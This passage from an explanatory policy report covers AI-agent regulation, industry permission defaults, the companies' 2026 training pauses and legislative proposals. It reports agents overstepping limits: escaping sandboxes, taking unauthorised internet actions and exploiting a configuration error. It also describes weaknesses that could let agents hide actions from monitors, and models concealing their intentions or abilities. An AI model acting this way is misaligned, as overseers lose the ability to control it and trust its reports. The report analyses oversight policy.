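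### What opponents say

The most common objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would catch up or move ahead. Trump makes this argument, and CBS found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. But in the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

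The argument is strongest against limits on training. American companies would lose much of their lead if they stopped training for two years while Chinese companies continued. The argument is much weaker against an approval rule, because a laboratory can train models just as quickly when shops need an employee's password to send a large refund. Against a licence, its strength depends on how long the review takes.

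Miotti replies that a superintelligence would threaten every country, whoever built it, so the United States should ban it at home while working with allies to prevent it abroad. This persuades only people who think nobody could control such a system. Someone who expects a superintelligence to obey its owner has good reason to want to build one first, or at least to stop a rival from doing so. Even people who accept the danger need a way to check that other countries comply, and one of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought verifying compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare".

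People also worry about losing AI's benefits. CBS's respondents expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs, which is partly why so few wanted to stop it. One interviewee at a leading company thought a line against automated AI research could prove pointless, because companies might cross it and find it was "not that big of a deal". By then, a ban would have delayed progress by years. Another described the opposite risk, that a line could come too late to be useful.

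Supporters reply that they want to stop only superintelligence and would leave useful AI alone. This reply is fairly convincing for a narrow ban like the one Miotti describes, but not for the Sanders–Casar pause, which would also delay large models built for medical research.

Vague definitions are harder to fix because making them more precise creates another problem. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders–Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, which METR estimates Anthropic's models already do. If meeting that one criterion were enough, products on sale today would be illegal, and a company could not tell from the word "superintelligence" that the ban applied to it.

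A legislator could replace the criterion with a number, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing, but several of Field and colleagues' interviewees saw a drawback in that too. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. The pause's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is clear, but it also covers Llama 3.1 405B, which nobody seriously considers a threat to governments.

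## How industry has responded

The leading AI companies have asked Congress for rules on the most powerful models, and over the same months some of them have made their own agents ask permission less often. These positions are consistent if the main danger is a future model that nobody can control, but less consistent if it is an ordinary agent that acts without anyone checking it.

### OpenAI's advice in 2023

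In 2023 OpenAI published its early thinking in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which treats human approval as a standard safeguard. Some decisions, such as a large irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of a mistake, so the user should authorise them. Developers should rule out other actions altogether, perhaps including control of weapons. They can also make an agent "time out" until a person reviews its work and lets it continue. This resembles the cap on unaided actions that IBM researcher Osogami proposed in 2025.

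OpenAI's researchers already saw weaknesses in this plan. A user who has to approve many actions has little time for each, so the researchers asked whether minimum review times could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". They warned that an agent might get round a blocked action by emailing somebody and persuading them to do it. They also doubted that existing sandboxes could hold highly capable agents. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026.

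### What agents ask about now

Agents released in 2025 followed this advice fairly closely. Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf, asked before submitting an order or sending an email, according to Futurism. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, asked before buying anything, required the user to supervise while it sent emails, and refused to make bank transfers, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*. Anthropic's Claude Code asked before every file change and command.

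By late 2026 the defaults had diverged.

| Product | What it asks a person about by default | How the customer can reduce the requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, using its cloud browser | Each new website, and each booking or payment | Let the agent vet websites, or allow them all |
| OpenAI's workspace agents for businesses | Actions that change something | Whoever builds the agent can change the setting |
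| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Working outside its project folder or using the network | Send requests to a reviewing model, or remove the limits |
| Claude Code, with a user present | Very little, because a second model reviews its actions | Skip the checks |
| Claude for Chrome, in the Cowork side panel | Only what its safety review refers to the user | Skip the checks |

Notebookcheck reports that in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent, permission to use a website does not cover the agent's actions there, and the user must confirm each booking and payment. OpenAI also discourages the setting that lets the agent open every website, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

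For coding, OpenAI relies more on access limits. Its *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex can edit files and run commands in its own folder without asking, but has no network access by default. Codex's approval requests go to the user unless the user switches on the reviewing model. In September 2026, OpenAI's guide to permissions still advised starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

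Businesses can loosen these defaults considerably. According to OpenAI, administrators can choose settings that range from requiring a prompt before ChatGPT reads an app's data to allowing every available action, where the app supports it. Businesses could not always check afterwards what an agent had done. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the withdrawn product, compliance logs would include conversations but not the agent's individual actions, so they would have been of little use to an inspector enforcing an approval rule.

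Anthropic has moved furthest from requiring human approval. It introduced its automated check, auto mode, as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and small-team customers in August. In October it announced auto mode as the default for most of its Claude apps. By late November, auto mode was the starting setting for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

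Even in auto mode, a second model by default blocks mass deletions of stored data, software releases to live systems and merges of code that no person has approved. It also stops Claude from launching another agent that would run in a loop without human approval or a sandbox. This amounts to a small prohibition on fully autonomous agents inside Anthropic's own product, though it applies to Claude and not to customers, who can still choose to skip the checks.

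A user who wants to lift a block has to be specific. For example, the user has to name the branch when allowing Claude to overwrite a project's shared history. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody present, Claude Code by default refuses any action that would need approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance.

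The check is less dependable for limits a user mentions in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The second model looks for these by rereading the conversation, and it can lose one when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold, and warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### The case for fewer requests

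The companies argue that constant requests for approval make people less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI built its reviewing model because frustrated users remove all the limits or write rules that allow far too much, such as every command beginning with "python". Others approve commands they do not understand.

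In an illustration using 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person for approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. If each request took a person eight seconds, about what Yan's participants spent, the reviewing model saved roughly an hour and a half and left three decisions, few enough that someone might consider each one carefully.

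The larger argument is that an agent that stops every few minutes barely functions as an agent. Trębacz and colleagues want agents to have the same permissions as employees in the "far future," which they say might arrive as soon as late 2026. A permanent rule requiring human approval would prevent that.

Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted Anthropic's auto mode because tired engineers were turning permission checks off, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has agents run experiments overnight and hand finished code to its engineers in the morning. Adobe's engineers likewise review finished changes to its pricing pages. Anthropic chose these examples for its own announcement. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit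 about 25% more code changes, though the most enthusiastic developers may have switched first.

Adobe and Nuro have moved human approval from each step to the finished result. That works for code because an engineer can reject a bad change before it goes live. It would not work for an agent that pays suppliers overnight, because the money would be sent before anyone reviewed the payments.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to list every AI agent they use, along with its passwords and network access, and to settle security, record-keeping and liability in their contracts with suppliers. It also recommends giving each agent the least access it needs, "with meaningful human oversight".

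The sharpest criticism has come from inside the industry. Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at Hugging Face, agree with OpenAI and Anthropic that people approve requests carelessly, but they blame the products. They say Anthropic's guidance depends on users giving instructions at the start and on the agent deciding when to check back with them, while guidance from Salesforce and Amazon Web Services describes a human role without accounting for how attention fades. They want developers to redesign agents around what a supervisor can see and remember, but the companies have mostly given the supervisor's job to another model.

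For routine coding, the companies have the better evidence, because automated checks catch far more dangerous commands in tests than people do. Their evidence is weaker on the dangers that worry Cohen and colleagues. OpenAI's reviewing model stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but Trębacz and colleagues say it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewing model does not check.

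Osogami, who works for IBM, wants the law to limit how long agents act unaided, but IBM sells watsonx, one of the four agents that Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted development of its models after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning after agents in its test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

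OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company announced the pause on the same day it disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one of them, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had "additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

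During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

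OpenAI itself decided when its security fixes were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

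On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, this time not in response to an incident. The company would postpone its next model's pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities) from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

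Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Of these measures, this comes closest to limiting recursive self-improvement, but the effect is probably small. Researchers can apparently keep using the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic temporarily gives up only the new model's added capability.

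None of this is a lasting limit on autonomy. OpenAI's ban on internet access during training limits what agents can reach, but they can still take thousands of steps inside the sandbox without human involvement. Anthropic's wait is an experiment the company can end. Neither measure applies to the agents the two companies sell, and Anthropic was extending auto mode to more customers in the same weeks.

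The companies reply that a lasting limit adopted by one firm would achieve little, because its competitors would carry on. OpenAI says even its short September pause hurt it competitively. This is a reasonable argument for a law, and both companies now make it.

### What the companies want from Congress

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and lobbied for it quietly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or injure about 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a laboratory's loss of control over a model or its agents. The process would run as follows:

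1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine the laboratory and its models periodically.
2. An evaluator who found such a danger to be imminent would report it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C.
4. The judge would decide whether to stop the model. No other agency could order a halt.

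Anthropic's draft bill has a much higher threshold than the Kill Switch Act, under which ten deaths or $100 million in damage would count as an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met Anthropic's threshold, since an attack on one company is unlikely to cost $1 billion. But a judge could stop a model under Anthropic's bill before it had harmed anyone, while the Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after an incident. It is unclear how a judge should treat unlikely disasters. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people is 100 deaths on average, but a company's lawyers could fairly say that nobody is likely to die.

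Anthropic calls these "sensible policies". A high threshold and a judge would also protect companies from an administration with a grudge. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, because the Commerce Department put export controls on two of its models in June. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that laboratories could pay their own evaluators. The draft allows this only if payment does not affect the evaluator's independence, which is hard to check. Truthout also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argued before the draft became public that rules have to change companies' incentives over what they test and fix. Anthropic's draft does little to change those incentives below its threshold, where a company could leave a known problem alone without risking a halt.

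Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further, calling for a federal law that would require risk assessments before each new round of training, before a company uses a model internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He argues that only a law, not voluntary measures, will secure wide compliance. Anthropic, which had listed its shares on the stock market 11 days before the essay, stands to gain from a law that binds its rivals while it delays its own model.

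OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in a 30 November essay to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each successive threshold. They worry that people who no longer understand what a system is doing could lose control of it, even if it is obedient. Like Cohen and colleagues, they want to limit capability, but their limit would rise as safeguards improve. It would require a way to measure how far a system's abilities exceed those of people, and a model that hides its abilities would make that measurement wrong.

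Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Proposal | Is it a prohibition? | Is it a licence? | Does it require approval of an agent's actions? |
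|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Only of a particular model, by court order | No, a company may release a model unless a judge stops it | No |
| Amodei's principle on testing | Only of models that a regulator finds too dangerous | Nearly, if testing has to come before release | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Temporarily, until safeguards are ready | Perhaps, if an official has to confirm the safeguards | No |
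| White House Accord | No | No | No |

The gap in the last column suits the companies because it lets them decide when their products require permission. They can also defend the gap on safety grounds, since a law requiring human approval would prevent them from relying on automated checks alone.

Trade associations have concentrated on who makes the rules. The technology trade group CCIA has argued for one national rulebook instead of a growing number of state laws. That would help a company selling the same agent in 50 states, but a national rulebook could contain a ban, a licensing requirement, an approval rule or almost no restrictions.

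Warner's AI AGENT Act would divide the industry because it would affect how companies make money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and user profiling, and to push agent providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. If an agent had to act only in its user's interest, it might ignore advertisements and impulse offers when shopping for a lamp, for example, and buy the cheapest suitable one. Platforms that depend on advertising therefore have a reason to oppose the bill, while a small agent company that Amazon has shut out would gain a legal right to access its platform.
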